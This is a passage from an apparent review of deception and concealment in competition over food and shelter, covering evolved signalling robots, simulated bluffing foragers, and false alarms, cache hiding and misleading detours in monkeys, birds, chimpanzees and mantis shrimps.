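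That result only partly fits the explanation. If mutation were the main reason robots still glowed near food, cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold should eventually reduce glowing by much more than a third. Perhaps 250 generations were too few for such weak selection to act. Alternatively, an occasional glow near food may have reduced a robot's fitness so little that selection would not remove it at any mutation rate.

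A rough calculation helps explain why robots still benefited from following the light. If eight robots are at the food, each glowing 12% of the time, and two others wander about glowing half the time, then on average about one robot is glowing at the food and one elsewhere. But the eight are crowded onto the food's disc, which covers only 2.4% of the arena, so blue light is about 40 times as dense there and the food is hard to hide. A robot that heads for a blue light has roughly an even chance of heading for the food, far better than if it set off in a random direction.

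### Hiding the food or luring rivals away

Floreano and colleagues described their result as deceptive signalling. They suggested that robots had evolved to glow far from the food because this misdirected other robots and reduced competition beside it.

The later experiment gives that reading only limited support. If the robots were using their lights as lures, they should have glowed more away from food than the initial random population did. Instead, selection reduced glowing, most of all at the food. The light elsewhere in the arena could have remained just because selection against it was weak there.

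Mitri came to a similar view in her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), which contains both experiments. She wrote that the unrelated robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals. The thesis chapter based on the 2007 paper no longer calls the strategy deceptive, and instead describes it as a signalling strategy that made the group perform worse.

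Mitri counts a signal as deceptive if receivers end up worse off than if they had never perceived it. The 4.7% loss seems to meet that condition, since colonies did better with the lights disabled. Individual scores make this less clear. She measured each robot's response to blue light on a scale from −1, always steering away, to 1, always approaching. Robots with a response of 0.09, a mild attraction, had the best average score, 0.29. Scores did not differ detectably from that best one for responses between −0.29 and 0.37, which included 97.7% of the robots. A robot that ignored the light did about as well as one that was mildly attracted to it, so mild attraction can't have lowered a robot's score much.

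The remaining 2.3% responded very strongly one way or the other and scored close to zero. Mitri attributes the colonies' loss to these robots, but they seem to account for only about half of it by her figures. If all the other robots had scored 0.29, these few would have pulled the average down by 2.2%. Slightly lower scores among the others could explain the rest of the loss.

So the robots mostly evolved to withhold information. Those that drove a long way towards a blue light with no food beneath it were misled in the stronger sense, but there is little sign that the light evolved to mislead them. The experiments in the 2007 and 2009 papers used such similar robots and breeding methods that the papers probably describe the same phenomenon under two names.

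Neither experiment compared different amounts of food. In a later experiment, Mitri reduced the radius of the food source from 10 to 8 centimetres, but she also reduced the groups from ten robots to eight, so that the robots still had to compete for space.

In the turn-taking model of a crowded patch, a robot that keeps one rival away raises its share of feeding time from 0.80 to 0.89 when there are ten visitors and eight places, as in both experiments. With only two places, the gain shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02. If the model is right, robots would do less to hide a much smaller food source. But it might easily be wrong about these robots, because a robot that reaches the food can stay there unless another pushes it off. Testing the prediction would mostly require changing the size of the food disc in a simulation.

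### Foragers that bluff about fighting

An agent can also keep rivals away from food without misrepresenting where the food is, by exaggerating how ready it is to fight. de Bourcier and Wheeler (1995), in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, simulated this with foragers that they called animats. (This is Michael Wheeler, not the Wheeler who studied capuchins.)

The animats lived on a flat plane scattered with food particles. They could smell food nearby and see one another from further away. At each step, the probability that an animat would move in a direction *d* was proportional to

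h·s(d) + a·v(d) + t(o)·v(o) + c

Here h is the animat's hunger, s(d) is the smell of food in direction d, a is the animat's aggression, and v(d) is how much other animats fill its view in that direction. The third term concerns the opposite direction, *o*, where t(o) is the threat the animat perceives and v(o) is how much other animats fill its view. The small constant c keeps every probability above zero. In practice, a hungry animat moves towards food, an aggressive one moves towards its neighbours, and a threatened one moves away from them. If two animats touched, they fought and both lost a great deal of energy.

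Each animat broadcast its aggression A to everyone in view, inflated by an inherited percentage C between 0 and 100:

S = A(1 + C/100)

Animats that ran out of energy died, and those that accumulated enough produced a single offspring; there was no separate score for selecting parents. A successful bluff cleared an area of rivals and left more food there for the bluffer.

de Bourcier and Wheeler varied the price of signalling. At the low price, an animat paid 0.002 units of energy for each unit of aggression it signalled, and in every run the most extreme bluffers, which exaggerated by 75% to 100%, did best. At a price a hundred times higher, the animats that exaggerated by less than 50% took over. An animat with an aggression of 100, the starting value, pays 0.4 units per step at the low price to claim twice that level. At the high price it pays 40, and a particle of food is worth 45. Some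 exaggeration still paid even then. When de Bourcier and Wheeler raised the price much further to try to enforce honesty, the whole population died out.

In a second experiment, the animats also inherited a weight between 0 and 2 by which they multiplied perceived threats. Signallers could now understate their aggression as well as exaggerate it, signalling anywhere from zero to double its true level. With the low penalty, heavy bluffers dominated most of the run, yet so did animats that gave threats the greatest weight. Animats had no other way to judge their neighbours, and those that ignored threats blundered into fights.

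When signalling took a lot of energy, most animats signalled less than half of their true aggression, while receivers again gave signals the greatest weight. If an animat signals half its aggression and its neighbour doubles what it hears, the neighbour reacts as it would to an honest signal taken at face value, but the signal uses half the energy. Whether a signal misleads therefore depends on how receivers have adapted to it as well as on how it compares with the truth. De Bourcier and Wheeler presented this as preliminary, based on two suggestive runs and trends they had noticed in other runs.

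*How Not to Murder Your Neighbor*, a companion paper by the same pair (Wheeler and Debourcier, 1995), similarly reports that animats bluff less when signalling handicaps the sender. It also reports that animats with reliable information about each other's strength spread out into something like territories.

These simulations varied the penalty for bluffing but not the food supply. The animats always started with 1,200 food particles, and at most 16 more arrived at each step. Adding food might not have made it plentiful for long, because well-fed animats breed, and the population would probably grow until each had about as little as before. The light experiments are better suited to studying scarcity because the number of robots in them was fixed.

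### Changing what the winner gets

Shortage might also matter by making each meal worth more. A 1985 mathematical model by Enquist gives a condition under which animals will honestly signal whether they are weak or strong, even if the signals cost nothing. Noble, in *Tough guys don't dance*, states it as

0.5v − c > v − d

where v is the value of the resource, c is the cost of a fight between equals, and d is the cost to a weak animal of being attacked by a strong one. A bluff can win the whole resource, whereas an even fight wins it half the time and costs c. But a weak animal that bluffs risks an attack that costs it d. Rearranged, the condition is d > 0.5v + c. If c is 20 and d is 80, honesty can last only while the resource is worth less than 120. A more valuable prize makes bluffing more tempting if the injuries stay the same.

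Noble simulated such contests in more detail and at first found no honest signalling. Two animats met over a resource worth 100 units. Each moved along a line with attack at one end and flight at the other, and could watch its opponent's movements. Strength varied from contest to contest, and a stronger opponent did more damage. Each animat knew its own strength but not its opponent's. An animat won when its opponent fled or lost 200 units of energy.

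After thousands of generations, strong animats almost always began by advancing. Weak ones sometimes retreated and sometimes advanced, and Noble considers it reasonable to call their advances attempted bluffs. The weak animats seem to have gained little from bluffing. When Noble made it impossible by preventing the animats from seeing each other's movements, about as many contests ended in all-out fights, and weaker animats won only slightly less often. When he let them see each other's actual strength, there were far fewer fights.

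Noble's result probably differs from de Bourcier and Wheeler's because the display gave his animats almost no information, so they had little to lose by ignoring it. He kept the value of the resource at 100 throughout, so the simulation cannot show whether a more valuable resource would have led to more bluffing.

### Changing the food supply

Reggia, Schulz and colleagues varied the food in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*. Their agents wandered over a 60-by-60 grid, eating at food sites that ran out and fleeing from predators. A single gene determined whether an agent announced food when it reached a site and reacted to other agents' announcements. Without selection, mutation alone would leave half the population signalling.

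In one set of runs without predators, they divided 1,600 units of food among different numbers of sites. When all the food was at one site, about half the agents signalled, so selection favoured neither type. When there were between 4 and 16 sites, signallers replaced the silent agents almost completely. Each site then held at least 100 units, and an agent could store only 30, so there was plenty to share. Across all their runs, food signalling was most likely to evolve where food was hard to find but abundant once found. This resembles the condition in Torney and colleagues' model of drifting food.

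Varying the number of agents also changed the amount of food per agent. With 1,600 units of food at eight sites, and with predators present, populations of 50 or fewer signalled no more than mutation alone would produce. In populations of 100 or more, about 90% of agents signalled about both food and predators. Doubling the population from 50 to 100 halves the food per agent, so honest signalling increased as food became scarcer. But Reggia and colleagues attribute the increase to having more listeners within hearing range, which was only six cells.

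Agents also kept announcing food when competition for it was stronger. In some runs, Reggia and colleagues chose parents regardless of how much food they had stored, so agents only had to survive. In others, they picked the two best-fed of ten candidates, and over 90% of a population of 250 still announced food. Predator alarms, however, nearly disappeared. In runs where agents could signal only about predators, 95% did so when survival was enough, compared with 4% when parents had to be the best fed of ten. Agents that heeded alarms lived longer but spent more time fleeing and less time eating.

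The experiment's design explains much of this apparent counterexample to the argument that competition favours concealment. One gene controlled both sending and receiving, so an agent that did not announce food also could not hear other agents' announcements. This ruled out the most profitable strategy, which was to listen without announcing. Agents also could not make false announcements, because they announced food only on arriving at it. Reggia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate sending from receiving. In the light experiments the two could evolve separately, and unrelated robots evolved to watch for others' lights while seldom showing their own at the food.

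Recent work in the same tradition examines how useful a signal is to the receiver. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes two simulated robots that look for a patch of food they can detect only by driving over it. Each can send a signal whose direction the other perceives. They share a genome and a score, and the patch has room for both, so neither has any reason to deceive. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal. Without the compass, three runs in a small arena produced three different solutions that worked about equally well: signalling at the food, signalling all the time, and not using the signal. In a larger arena, where food was harder to find, signalling at the food clearly outperformed searching alone.

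The compass result came from a single run, but it suggests another way to test the robots that hid their food, which is to make food and poison glow in different colours. In the original experiment, the robots could always see the red lights at both places, so their rivals' blue lights mainly helped them choose between the two. If the colours had differed, a robot would not have needed its rivals' lights, and a feeding robot would have gained nothing by turning off its own.

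## False alarms that clear rivals from food

A false alarm can drive away rivals that are already eating, because most animals run for cover at an alarm. A robot that darkened its light beside the food, by contrast, only stopped more rivals from coming.

In an experiment with capuchins, Wheeler put banana pieces on platforms in the trees 321 times between May 2005 and December 2006. Each time, one or two observers each followed a single monkey until the bananas were gone. The 499 follows lasted a little over five minutes on average, and monkeys gave false alarms in 25 of them, or 5%.

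No neighbour fled in 15 of those 25 cases. At least one fled in the other ten, and in seven of these the caller probably ate more as a result. Four callers climbed onto a platform that others had just left, and three were already on one and carried on eating. In the remaining three cases, a monkey that hadn't fled kept the caller off the platform. Just over a quarter of the false alarms probably brought the caller more food, which may be enough to make a few seconds of calling worthwhile.

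### Telling a false alarm from a mistake

An observer on the forest floor cannot be sure what a monkey in a tree has seen, so Wheeler needed rules for deciding which alarms were false. The call he studied is the "hiccup", which capuchins give when they see cats and snakes. A single hiccup means little. Monkeys often produce one when they are in danger of falling, and others rarely react. Wheeler counted only bursts of at least two hiccups within three seconds, which are typical of encounters with cats and vipers. He then excluded a burst if any of these applied:

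- there was a cat, a snake or something a monkey might mistake for one, or the caller itself fled, made threats or suddenly looked at the ground;
- another monkey had given an alarm in the previous minute;
- another monkey was attacking the caller.

The rules removed 35 of the 60 bursts. Four of these were reactions to possible threats, 15 to other monkeys' alarms and 16 to attacks. Checking the caller's own behaviour is the most useful step for excluding honest mistakes, because a monkey that mistakes a log for a wild cat should act as if a cat were there. The rule about attacks probably also excludes some deceptive calls, because an attack often ends abruptly when the victim calls.

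The possibility that stress causes the calls is harder to rule out. Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014) tested this in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys* by measuring traces of stress hormones in the droppings of two wild groups. In capuchins these traces peak two to four hours after a stressful event, so the researchers could match droppings to particular meals.

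Hormone levels did not match the pattern of calling. They were lower when the monkeys had been feeding from platforms than when they foraged naturally, although false alarms are far more common at platforms. When the food was clumped, monkeys that never gave false alarms tended to have slightly higher levels than those that did. Callers' levels were also no higher when they called. Wheeler and colleagues think the monkeys most likely learn to associate calling with getting food, but they do not rule out physiological causes that nobody has examined.

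However, hormones may be a poor guide to anxiety. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues, in *Feeling anxious?*, measured how often capuchins scratched themselves, because primates scratch more in situations likely to cause anxiety and less when given drugs that reduce it. Their results suggest that a capuchin must be anxious to give a false alarm, but that anxiety alone does not explain the pattern of calling. They suggest that some form of decision-making may also play a part.

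Artiga and Paternotte prefer a definition under which a behaviour is deceptive only if it exists because it misinforms. A capuchin's false alarm meets that condition if the monkey has learned to call because others then leave the bananas. It does not if the call is only an outburst of anxiety that happens to clear the platform, even though the caller eats just as well.

Wang and colleagues borrowed Wheeler's approach to study a band of golden snub-nosed monkeys in the Qinling Mountains of China, where people put out food for them every morning and afternoon. With ten cameras around the feeding site, they recorded 200 feeds, 50 in each season. They analysed 7,772 alarm calls:

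| Apparent reason for the call | Number of calls |
|---|---|
| Possible threat | 221 |
| Attack by another monkey | 142 |
| Response to another alarm | 3,494 |
| None of these, so classed as deceptive | 3,915 |

Calls in the last group outnumbered those prompted by possible threats by almost 18 to one. These monkeys may deceive each other constantly, or the "chuck" call may have less to do with predators than the label "alarm" suggests. Wang and colleagues themselves caution that the call may express general alertness or distress, and the ratio is a reason to take that caveat seriously. Rules like Wheeler's can show that there was no apparent danger when a monkey called, but not that the call normally signals danger.

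There is some evidence that chucks work as false alarms. Wang and colleagues report seeing many cases of monkeys fleeing the food after a call. In their video, an adult female calls from outside the feeding site, other families scatter, and she goes in to eat. When plotted by pitch and time, a few calls classed as deceptive also looked similar to calls prompted by real disturbances, but the researchers did not test that similarity statistically or play the two kinds of call to the monkeys.

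Receivers showed no clear counter-strategy. Adult females gave more of the suspect calls than males or juveniles did, so receivers should have reacted less to them if they were discounting unreliable callers. Receivers reacted to adult females about as often as to anyone else. Other species are more sceptical. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt note that capuchins often ignore alarms at contested food, and Cunha and Griesser (2021) report in *Who do you trust?* that Siberian jays often ignore warnings from neighbouring groups.

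### Calling instead of fighting

Capuchins fit the expectation that strong animals fight for food while weak ones deceive. Wheeler classed the top six monkeys in his group as dominant, because only they could keep others off the platforms. Subordinates gave 24 of the 25 false alarms, but there were three times as many subordinates as dominants in the sample, so they would have given about 19 if rank made no difference. A comparison of monkeys with at least 20 follows each is more convincing. Seven of the eight subordinates gave a false alarm during their first 20 follows, and none of the four dominants did.

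The callers were also well placed to benefit. They gave 20 of the 25 alarms within two metres of a platform with food on it, though they spent only about 43% of their time that close. A monkey calling from further away would risk arriving after the others had returned.

In Møller's 1988 experiment, as Wheeler describes it, great tits gave false alarms when birds of similar or higher rank were present, but not when the only other birds were ones they could easily drive off with threats. A middle-ranking tit might therefore threaten some companions and deceive others, depending on how it ranks against the birds at the feeder.

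The snub-nosed monkeys fit this pattern only partly. They live in families of one male and several females, and the families are ranked. Wang and colleagues expected more false alarms from low-ranking families but found no significant difference. They suggest that high-ranking families also benefit from avoiding fights, in which even the winner loses something. Within families, adult males gave false alarms least often and females most often, which would make sense if males can simply take food that females must get in other ways.

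Females might instead just call more in general. Wang and colleagues argue against this by citing an earlier study that found similar rates of chucks in males and females when the monkeys weren't feeding. But that study included only two males, which is too few to settle the matter. It recorded 16 calls from the two males and 223 from 16 females, an average of 8 per male and about 14 per female.

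Arctic foxes may be an exception to the rule about strength. Wang and colleagues mention that adults give warning calls to drive away their own cubs and get food back from them. A parent is presumably strong enough to take the food by force, and under Hamilton's rule it has a reason to let the cubs eat. The evidence is anecdotal.

A weaker animal can also take advantage of a real predator by not warning its rivals. In *Selective selfishness in alarm calling behaviour*, Krama, Krams and colleagues (2023) studied crested tits in Latvia, where young males spend the winter in groups with unrelated adults. The researchers flew a cardboard sparrowhawk along a fishing line over a feeder when only the feeding bird could see it. In early winter, young and adult males warned each other. By December, the young males gave adult males about half as many warnings as they received from them, but still warned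 willow tits, a different species.

A young crested tit needs a territory to breed, and an adult's death can free one. Krama and colleagues therefore interpret the young birds' silence as selfish. Another possible explanation is that adults ignore inexperienced callers, so the young birds stop warning them. Krama and colleagues think this is unlikely because the young birds kept warning willow tits. The hawk was cardboard, so the experiment can't show whether the silence ever gets an adult killed.

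In the Kalahari Desert of southern Africa, insect-eating birds called fork-tailed drongos steal food from other species, either by attacking them or by giving false alarm calls. *Kleptoparasitism by attacks versus false alarm calls in fork-tailed drongos* (Flower and Gribble, 2012) reports that false alarms were more common when the food was small or the victim was large. Large victims defend their food more often, which makes attacking them harder, and a small item may not be worth a fight.

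False alarms were no more likely to succeed than attacks, according to an account of this work from the University of Cape Town's Percy FitzPatrick Institute. But a drongo whose false alarm failed could still attack, with as good a chance as if it had never called, so calling first gave it two chances at the food. Drongos seldom took the second chance. The institute suggests that they don't begin every theft with a false alarm because victims would stop responding if they heard too many.

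### Drongos that change their calls

Drongos depend on the animals they steal food from, such as pied babblers and meerkats. They follow these animals for hours at a time and give true alarms when a predator approaches, which lets the animals spend less time on the lookout and more time feeding. When one of the animals finds food worth stealing, the drongo may give a false alarm and take what the animal leaves behind.

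*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports that drongos steal 23% of their food by weight. In Flower's earlier fieldwork, about half of thefts involved a false alarm, according to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*. Deception would therefore supply roughly 12% of a drongo's food, or somewhat less, since drongos tend to use force for the larger items.

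Each drongo has between 9 and 32 types of alarm call, with an average of 17. Across the population, Flower recorded 51 types in false alarms, of which 45 were imitations of other species. In principle, a large repertoire could help a drongo because some calls may frighten a victim more than others, and because the drongo can switch to a new call when its victim stops believing the last one.

To test whether some calls are more frightening than others, Flower and colleagues gave food to 20 pied babblers and played them recordings of drongos. Babblers took longer to go back to feeding after an imitated alarm than after a drongo's own alarm call. It made no difference whether the drongo was imitating a babbler or a starling. That is slightly puzzling, because drongos imitate a species' alarm, if they can, more often when robbing that species than when robbing others. Flower and colleagues suggest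 that matching the victim may be a good rule of thumb when the value of each call keeps changing.

A second experiment tested the advantage of changing calls. Each of 22 babblers heard three alarms, 20 minutes apart. The birds' responses became shorter when all three alarms were the same, but not when the third was different. This held whether the change was from a drongo's own call to an imitated starling alarm or the other way round, so a new call worked even if it was less frightening.

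Wild drongos seem to take advantage of this. In 151 cases where a drongo tried to rob the same target again, it used a different call 74% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence, since a bird choosing at random among 17 equally common calls would change about 94% of the time. But drongos changed calls more often after a failed theft than after a successful one, which is better evidence. After a failure, attempts with a new call were also more likely to succeed than those that repeated the old one. Both differences were barely statistically significant, but the babblers' reactions to the recordings are a good reason to believe them.

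This flexibility is hard to explain if a drongo's false alarms are a fixed reaction to the sight of food, but it does not show that drongos understand what babblers believe. A bird could behave in much the same way by repeating calls that had worked and changing those that had failed, and Flower and his colleagues warn that similar behaviour in different species need not have the same mechanism. They also doubt that changing calls would work indefinitely. Victims may eventually get used to the whole repertoire, and a species that could recognise individual drongos might learn to distrust a bird whatever call it used.

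### Clumped food and scarce food

Wheeler compared each monkey's calling under different conditions and found that false alarms varied with how clumped the food was, but not clearly with how much there was. Eleven callers had been followed often enough to compare. Eight of them gave false alarms in a larger share of experiments when the bananas were on one to three platforms than when they were on four to six. Two did the opposite and one showed no difference. A result this strong would arise by chance about three times in 100. For quantity, eight monkeys called more when there were more than ten bananas, and three called more when there were ten or fewer. Wheeler had expected the opposite, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

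The two sets of figures, eight to two and eight to three, are almost the same. The statistical test gave different results for them because it also takes into account how much each monkey's calling changed. With so few monkeys, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of quantity.

Quantity and layout also varied together, with small meals usually clumped. By Wheeler's count, the bananas were on three platforms or fewer in 81% of follows with under ten bananas, compared with 33% of those with ten or more. If clumping encourages false alarms, small meals should have had more of them even if quantity made no difference. They did not, which makes it less likely that the experiment missed an effect of shortage.

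Differences in meal length could have hidden an effect of the amount of food, though. Observers followed a monkey until the bananas ran out, so larger meals presumably lasted longer and gave the monkey more time to raise a false alarm. Wheeler recorded only whether the monkey raised one at any point during the meal.

Kean and colleagues worked in Iguazú from June to August, when the fruit and insects that capuchins prefer are scarce. The monkeys gave false alarms at the banana platforms, but the researchers saw none when there were no bananas out. Adding food in the lean season therefore brought on the false alarms. A hungry monkey gains nothing by clearing its rivals away from scattered insects. But bananas are also much better food than capuchins can usually find in winter, so the platforms changed the quality of the food as well as its layout.

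In Møller's experiment, great tits also gave more false alarms when food was clumped. This makes two species in which weaker animals responded when an experimenter rearranged the food. There is no comparable evidence for either species that reducing the amount of food has the same effect.

The best evidence that shortage affects deception comes from the snub-nosed monkeys. They gave 1.145 calls classed as deceptive per individual per hour in winter, when natural food is most limited, compared with 0.711 in spring, 0.680 in autumn and 0.633 in summer. The winter rate was 81% above the summer rate, and winter still differed from the other seasons after Wang and colleagues allowed for the weather, the time of day and the number of families present.

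Season is only a proxy for scarcity, however. People fed these monkeys all year, so the winter shortage was in the surrounding forest. The monkeys may also have needed more energy in winter to keep warm. Calls were more frequent in bad weather and in the mornings, after the longer gap between feeds, and hunger could explain both. They were also more frequent when more families were present, which reflects crowding. Within each feed, calls peaked at the start, when the most food was presumably on the ground, and then declined. These patterns fit hunger and crowding better than they fit the amount of food in front of the monkeys. They would also fit a distress call that does not deceive other monkeys.

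Shortage can therefore mean less food at the place where animals compete, or less food everywhere else. Wheeler varied the amount of food at the contested place and found no clear effect. The seasonal results concern food elsewhere, and they are as we would expect if scarcity encourages deception mainly by making honest foraging less rewarding.

Drongos behave as if something similar applies to them. According to the University of Cape Town's *The sneaky bird catches the worm* (2012), they steal mostly in winter, when the flies they normally eat decline and, as Flower explains, stealing is much more rewarding than foraging. But drongos use force in about half of their thefts, and the seasonal pattern covers thefts by both force and deception. It shows that drongos steal more when food is short, but not whether shortage makes them more inclined to steal by deception.

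## Hiding food, leading rivals away and bluffing over shelter

Ravens that find a dead moose eat little of it on the spot. When there is competition, a bird that gets to the meat fills its throat pouch, flies a few hundred metres, pushes the load into a crevice, covers it with debris and returns for more. In *Social cognition in ravens*, Bugnyar argues that ravens cache food mainly to get it out of companions' reach, since they usually recover it within a few hours or days.

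Hiding meat only works if no rival sees where it goes. Bugnyar and Kotrschal (2002) report in *Observational learning and the raiding of food caches in ravens, Corvus corax* that captive ravens had to watch another bird make a cache in order to find and rob it. A raven that watches is a serious threat because it remembers the place for at least a day. Ravens therefore move away from others before caching, or put an obstacle between themselves and the others. Most of this is withholding information, though raiders sometimes mislead rivals. Bugnyar describes a raven that is on its way to rob a cache when another bird appears. The raider starts digging about ten metres from the right place, and the newcomer drives it off and digs there too. When the newcomer finds nothing and leaves, the raider goes to the cache.

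Scrub-jays in western North America take similar precautions. They cache food in shade, behind barriers or far from an onlooker, as *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* summarises. If they can't keep the place secret, they wait for the onlooker to leave and then move the food. Emery and Clayton reported in 2001 that only jays that had stolen from other birds did this. Working with Dally, the two researchers later found that jays also take account of which onlooker saw which cache.

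When observed, grey squirrels space their caches more widely and dig with their backs to the observers, according to *The Case for Animal Privacy in the Design of Technologically Supported Environments*. Steele and colleagues have also described grey squirrels digging and covering empty holes, which could waste a thief's time.

In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, fox squirrels spent 7.1 seconds covering a cache when other squirrels were present and 5.1 seconds when none were. The difference between seasons was larger. They spent 8.5 seconds in summer, when natural food was scarce, and 5.2 in autumn. But summer and autumn differ in more than the food supply, and a squirrel might cover a nut more carefully when nuts are scarce even if no thief is watching.

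### Leading a rival to the wrong place

An animal that knows where food is can lose it to rivals that follow. In the 1970s Menzel hid food in a one-acre enclosure in view of one young chimpanzee, then released the chimpanzee with its group. Hirata (2001), in *Behavior and cognition of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in social situations*, recounts that the informed chimpanzees mostly tried to bring the others along, by tapping them on the shoulder or glancing back at them. But whenever one young female uncovered the food, a dominant companion raced over, kicked or bit her, and took all of it, so she stopped uncovering food while that animal was near. On a few trials she led the group somewhere else, then hurried back to the food while the dominant was away.

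Coussi-Korbel (1994) reported similar behaviour in mangabeys, which are African monkeys. A young male knew where the food was, but a dominant male took it from him several times. The young male then began taking an indirect route that misled the dominant male.

The best-known bird to lead rivals away from food is a raven. In *Leading a conspecific away from food in ravens (Corvus corax)?*, Bugnyar and Kotrschal (2004) had four ravens search clusters of boxes for food. A subordinate male found most of it, and the dominant male started pushing him off the boxes he had opened. When these losses became heavy, the subordinate moved to clusters without food and opened boxes there. The dominant often came over to look, which gave the subordinate a head start at the boxes with food. After a while, the dominant stopped following him and began to search for food on his own.

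The chimpanzee, mangabey and raven results each come from a single deceptive animal. All three animals changed their behaviour after a stronger one had repeatedly taken their food, as we would expect if competition produced the detour. None of the studies varied the amount of food.

Pigs have been studied in larger numbers, but the clearest finding is about the rival of the pig that knows where the food is. In *Social tactics of pigs in a competitive foraging task*, Byrne, Held and colleagues tested 16 pigs in pairs in an arena with food in one of eight buckets. One pig in each pair knew in advance which bucket held the food. Dominant pigs learned to exploit what subordinates knew, and *Studies in social cognition from primates to pigs* attributes this mostly to rapid learning about the subordinate's behaviour. *Domestic pigs, Sus scrofa, adjust their foraging behaviour* reports a further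 experiment in which seven subordinates searched for a large and a small helping of food, alone or with different companions. A subordinate could in principle give up the small helping as a decoy. The pigs foraged differently depending on who was with them, but this is much weaker evidence of deception than the use of a decoy would be.

### How a chimpanzee could learn a detour

Hirata and Matsuzawa (2001), in *Tactics to obtain a hidden food item in chimpanzee pairs (Pan troglodytes)*, recorded one such contest day by day, in enough detail to ask whether reward alone could explain it. Each morning an experimenter hid a banana in one of five upturned cups in an outdoor compound. In the relevant trials, a subordinate chimpanzee, Chloe, could see where it was hidden. Pendesa, who was dominant, could see Chloe watching but couldn't see where the banana was. About three minutes later a door opened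 and both could go out.

For the first 19 days, Pendesa searched on her own or threatened Chloe, and the two swapped roles several times. From day 20, Pendesa began heading wherever Chloe was going, but always too late. Chloe went straight to the right cup on days 20 to 23 and got the banana every time.

On day 24 Pendesa changed tactics and ran to cut Chloe off. The banana was in cup 4. Chloe was about six metres from it when she saw Pendesa coming. She stopped, turned and headed for cup 2, which was empty. Pendesa caught up with her just short of it and twice jumped up threateningly. Chloe moved off a few metres and waited. Then Pendesa went to look in cup 2, and Chloe walked back to cup 4 and found the banana. This took 23 seconds from the moment Chloe stopped.

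The table covers that day and the next seven. A day counts as misleading if Chloe headed for an empty cup after seeing Pendesa approach or follow her.

| Day | Share of Chloe's route on the direct path | Misleading? | Who got the banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 58% | Yes | Chloe |
| 25 | 38% | Yes | Chloe |
| 26 | 100% | No | Pendesa |
| 27 | 73% | Yes | Chloe |
| 28 | 59% | Yes | Pendesa |
| 29 | 100% | No | Pendesa |
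| 30 | 72% | Yes | Chloe |
| 31 | 42% | No | Pendesa |

Chloe got the banana on four of the five days she headed for an empty cup, and on none of the other three days. Given these results, an animal that simply repeats what has worked would come to prefer heading for an empty cup.

Reward can't explain Chloe's first detour, since going straight to the food had worked on the previous four days. But Chloe, as the subordinate, had good reason to stop and turn aside when Pendesa ran at her, and on day 24 there happened to be a cup in that direction for Pendesa to inspect. Chloe then got a banana. She only had to learn to turn away from the food when Pendesa came close and go back when Pendesa was busy, which requires no idea of what Pendesa believes.

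Hirata and Matsuzawa reject the suggestion that Chloe was merely avoiding Pendesa, citing day 28. That morning the two embraced, Chloe patted and stroked Pendesa's back, and they exchanged glances before Chloe set off towards an empty cup. Pendesa overtook her and looked inside, but this time turned back so quickly that both reached the baited cup almost together, and Pendesa took the banana. Chloe was certainly not fleeing that day, but she had already won three bananas after heading for an empty cup, so habit could explain what she did, even if fear explains her behaviour on day 24.

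They have stronger grounds for ruling out forgetfulness. On day 24, Chloe was heading directly for the right cup until she saw Pendesa, and she went back to it without checking the empty one. Day 26 is harder to square with the reward account, because Chloe went straight for the banana after two successful detours. But that is only one day, and animals that learn by trial and error do not repeat every success.

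The researchers were more interested in whether Pendesa understood that Chloe knew something. On the last three days, neither animal saw the banana being hidden. On the first of these days, Pendesa searched for herself and largely ignored Chloe, which Hirata and Matsuzawa take as evidence of such understanding. But she looked at Chloe ten times the next day and seven times the day after, about as often as when Chloe knew where the banana was. If Pendesa had worked out that Chloe didn't know, she had little reason to keep watching her.

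By this stage Chloe had lost so many bananas that she had mostly given up, and she sat in a neutral part of the compound while Pendesa searched. Pendesa was the subordinate in another pair, with a chimpanzee called Pan. When she lost food to Pan's threats she sometimes dashed for it, but she too eventually lost interest, and Hirata and Matsuzawa report no misleading detours by her. In three further pairs, the chimpanzees avoided each other altogether. Across the five pairs, one chimpanzee misled a rival, and did so for about a week.

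A laboratory contest between capuchins gives reason to doubt that such detours always work as tricks. A subordinate could see which of two boxes held food and could open either. The dominant couldn't see the food or open a box, but could reach into an open one. Two of four subordinates sometimes opened the empty box first, in 9 of 57 trials and 9 of 70. They almost stopped doing this when the dominant was absent and the food instead dropped out of reach at random on about a third of trials, so losing food was not enough to cause the behaviour. Opening the empty box first looked like a decoy, but it did not detectably help either monkey. When the contest resumed, one of them did it five more times and lost the food every time.

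### Threats from a soft shell

Animals also compete for shelter. The mantis shrimp *Gonodactylus bredini* defends its cavity by striking intruders. After it moults, it cannot fight until its new shell hardens, but some newly moulted residents threaten intruders anyway. Caldwell and Steger first observed this bluff, according to the University of Rochester, and Adams later watched hundreds of confrontations in the same species. The evidence from mantis shrimps is therefore much broader than the evidence from one chimpanzee or one raven.

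The bluff can work because an intruder that wants to test it has to risk a blow. Suppose a cavity is worth V to the intruder, an attack on a hard-shelled resident costs D, and a soft resident gives up the cavity when attacked. If a proportion *m* of the residents that threaten are soft, attacking pays when

mV > (1 − m)D

or, rearranged, when m > D/(V + D). If a blow costs three times what the cavity is worth, the intruder should back down unless more than three quarters of threatening residents are bluffing. They will usually be well below that. Suppose 10% of all residents are soft and all of them threaten, while half of the hard-shelled ones do. Then only about 18% of threats are bluffs.

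By the same inequality, the bluff fails if so many residents moult at once that most threats are bluffs, if the intruder is big enough that a blow would do it little harm, or if it can tell in some other way that this resident is soft. An intruder should also attack more readily when cavities are scarce. If the cavity becomes three times as valuable and the blow does the same harm, the threshold for attacking falls from 75% to 50%.

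In the simulations of fighting animats, Enquist's condition for honest signalling concerned the bluffer's side of such a contest, and a more valuable prize made bluffing more tempting. A shortage of shelter therefore gives a soft resident more reason to threaten, but it also gives an intruder more reason to call the bluff. Which effect is stronger depends on how badly each would be hurt. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons modelled these fights mathematically and showed that bluffing can persist in a stable system of communication, but their result doesn't establish how a shortage of shelter would affect it.

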